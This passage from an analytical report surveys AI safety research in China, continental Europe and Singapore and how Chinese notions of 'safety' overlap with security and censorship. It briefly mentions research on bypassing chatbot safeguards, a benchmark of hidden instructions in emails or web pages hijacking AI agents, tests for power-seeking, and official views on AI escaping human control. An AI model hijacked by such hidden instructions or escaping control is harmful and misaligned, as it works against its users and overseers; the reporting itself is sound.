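The dialogues are good evidence that fear of losing control of AI is not confined to the West. They are weaker evidence of what Chinese academics generally think, because only 11 professors at Chinese institutions appear in the first four rows of the table, and six of them work at Tsinghua. But several have unusual influence. Yao and Xue help to lead the new safety association, and the scientists met senior Chinese officials after both the Beijing and Shanghai discussions. The organisers report that officials in Beijing were enthusiastic about the red lines, but name no law or policy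 that resulted.

### Continental Europe

Several European researchers came to language-model safety through research on robustness. In 2020, researchers at Tübingen in Germany, EPFL in Switzerland and two American universities launched the RobustBench leaderboard for image classifiers. One of them, Maksym Andriushchenko, later studied ways to bypass chatbots' safeguards. In 2025 he started a group on AI safety and alignment in Tübingen.

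ETH Zurich hired Florian Tramèr in 2022. Two years earlier, he had helped show that 13 defences for image classifiers failed against attacks designed for them. In 2024, his group released a test of whether instructions hidden in emails or web pages can hijack an AI agent. A computer security researcher could do this work without any opinion on whether AI could cause human extinction. However, one ETH doctoral student, Chen Xin, signed the Ditchley Park, Venice and Shanghai statements alongside far more senior scientists.

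France has an active safety centre outside its universities, the Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA (CeSIA). In February 2026, CeSIA and the Paris Peace Forum began consulting researchers and funders in ten countries about how to fund research that anticipates the misuse of AI. The Paris Peace Forum (2026) concluded that current funding "falls short of the need". Researchers and funders in the field are likely to think so, but the conclusion is consistent with the largest grants having gone mostly to American and British organisations.

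### Singapore

In Singapore, the same people often work for a university and the government. Kwok-Yan Lam, for example, is both a professor of computer science at Nanyang Technological University and executive director of the country's AI Safety Institute. He signed the Beijing and Venice statements.

Singapore also brings together researchers from rival countries. In May 2026 it held its second scientific exchange on AI safety, to encourage governments and companies to fund enough safety research to keep up with AI's growing capabilities. Singapore AISI's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) lists researchers from the National University of Singapore, Fudan and Zhejiang universities in China, the Chinese company Huawei, and Japan's AI Safety Institute among the participants. A research agenda that such a group can agree on is useful, but attending the meeting doesn't commit anyone to carrying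 it out.

### Does "safety" mean the same thing?

The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, so a Chinese report on AI *anquan* may be about preventing AI from harming people, preventing hackers from stealing a company's data, or both. Concordia tries to count only safety, though it includes adversarial attacks and the use of AI to make weapons.

Official tests in China use a broader idea of safety than Concordia does. *Chinese AISI Counterparts* describes how the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government think tank, checks models for gender bias, violent content and violations of "public order and morality". *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) reports on a new state-led benchmark that covers data leaks and hallucinations (false statements that language models make up). Silva would probably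 class gender bias as ethics and hallucinations as reliability, and has no class for public morality.

The *Digital Rights Report* (2026) from the campaign group Human Rights in China summarises research that found political requirements in China's technical standards for generative AI. Developers can use the same training to stop a chatbot from explaining how to make a bomb and from criticising the government. A higher score on a Chinese safety test could therefore mean better protection, more effective censorship, or both.

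University research in China contains both ideas of safety. One Shanghai AI Laboratory benchmark tests for Chinese values such as harmony as well as for harmlessness. A Tianjin University benchmark tests for power-seeking and self-awareness, topics likely to interest researchers at Berkeley's centre. Censorship research can't explain much of the rise in Chinese papers, because Concordia left most research on content and data security out of its count.

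Loss of control has had a lower official priority in China. One major state-affiliated think tank accepted that very advanced AI might escape human control but ranked this as a medium-to-low priority because it was unlikely to happen soon (Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*). That may be changing, as *AI Safety in China* reported in September 2026 that China's AI regulator had drawn attention to loss of control and to the biological risks of AI.

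In the same month, China's foreign ministry dismissed an American proposal to slow AI development as "fearmongering". But *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (Lee, 2026) reports that President Xi insisted during his visit to Washington that AI must stay under human control. A government can hold both positions if it takes the danger seriously but suspects that its rival would gain from a slowdown.
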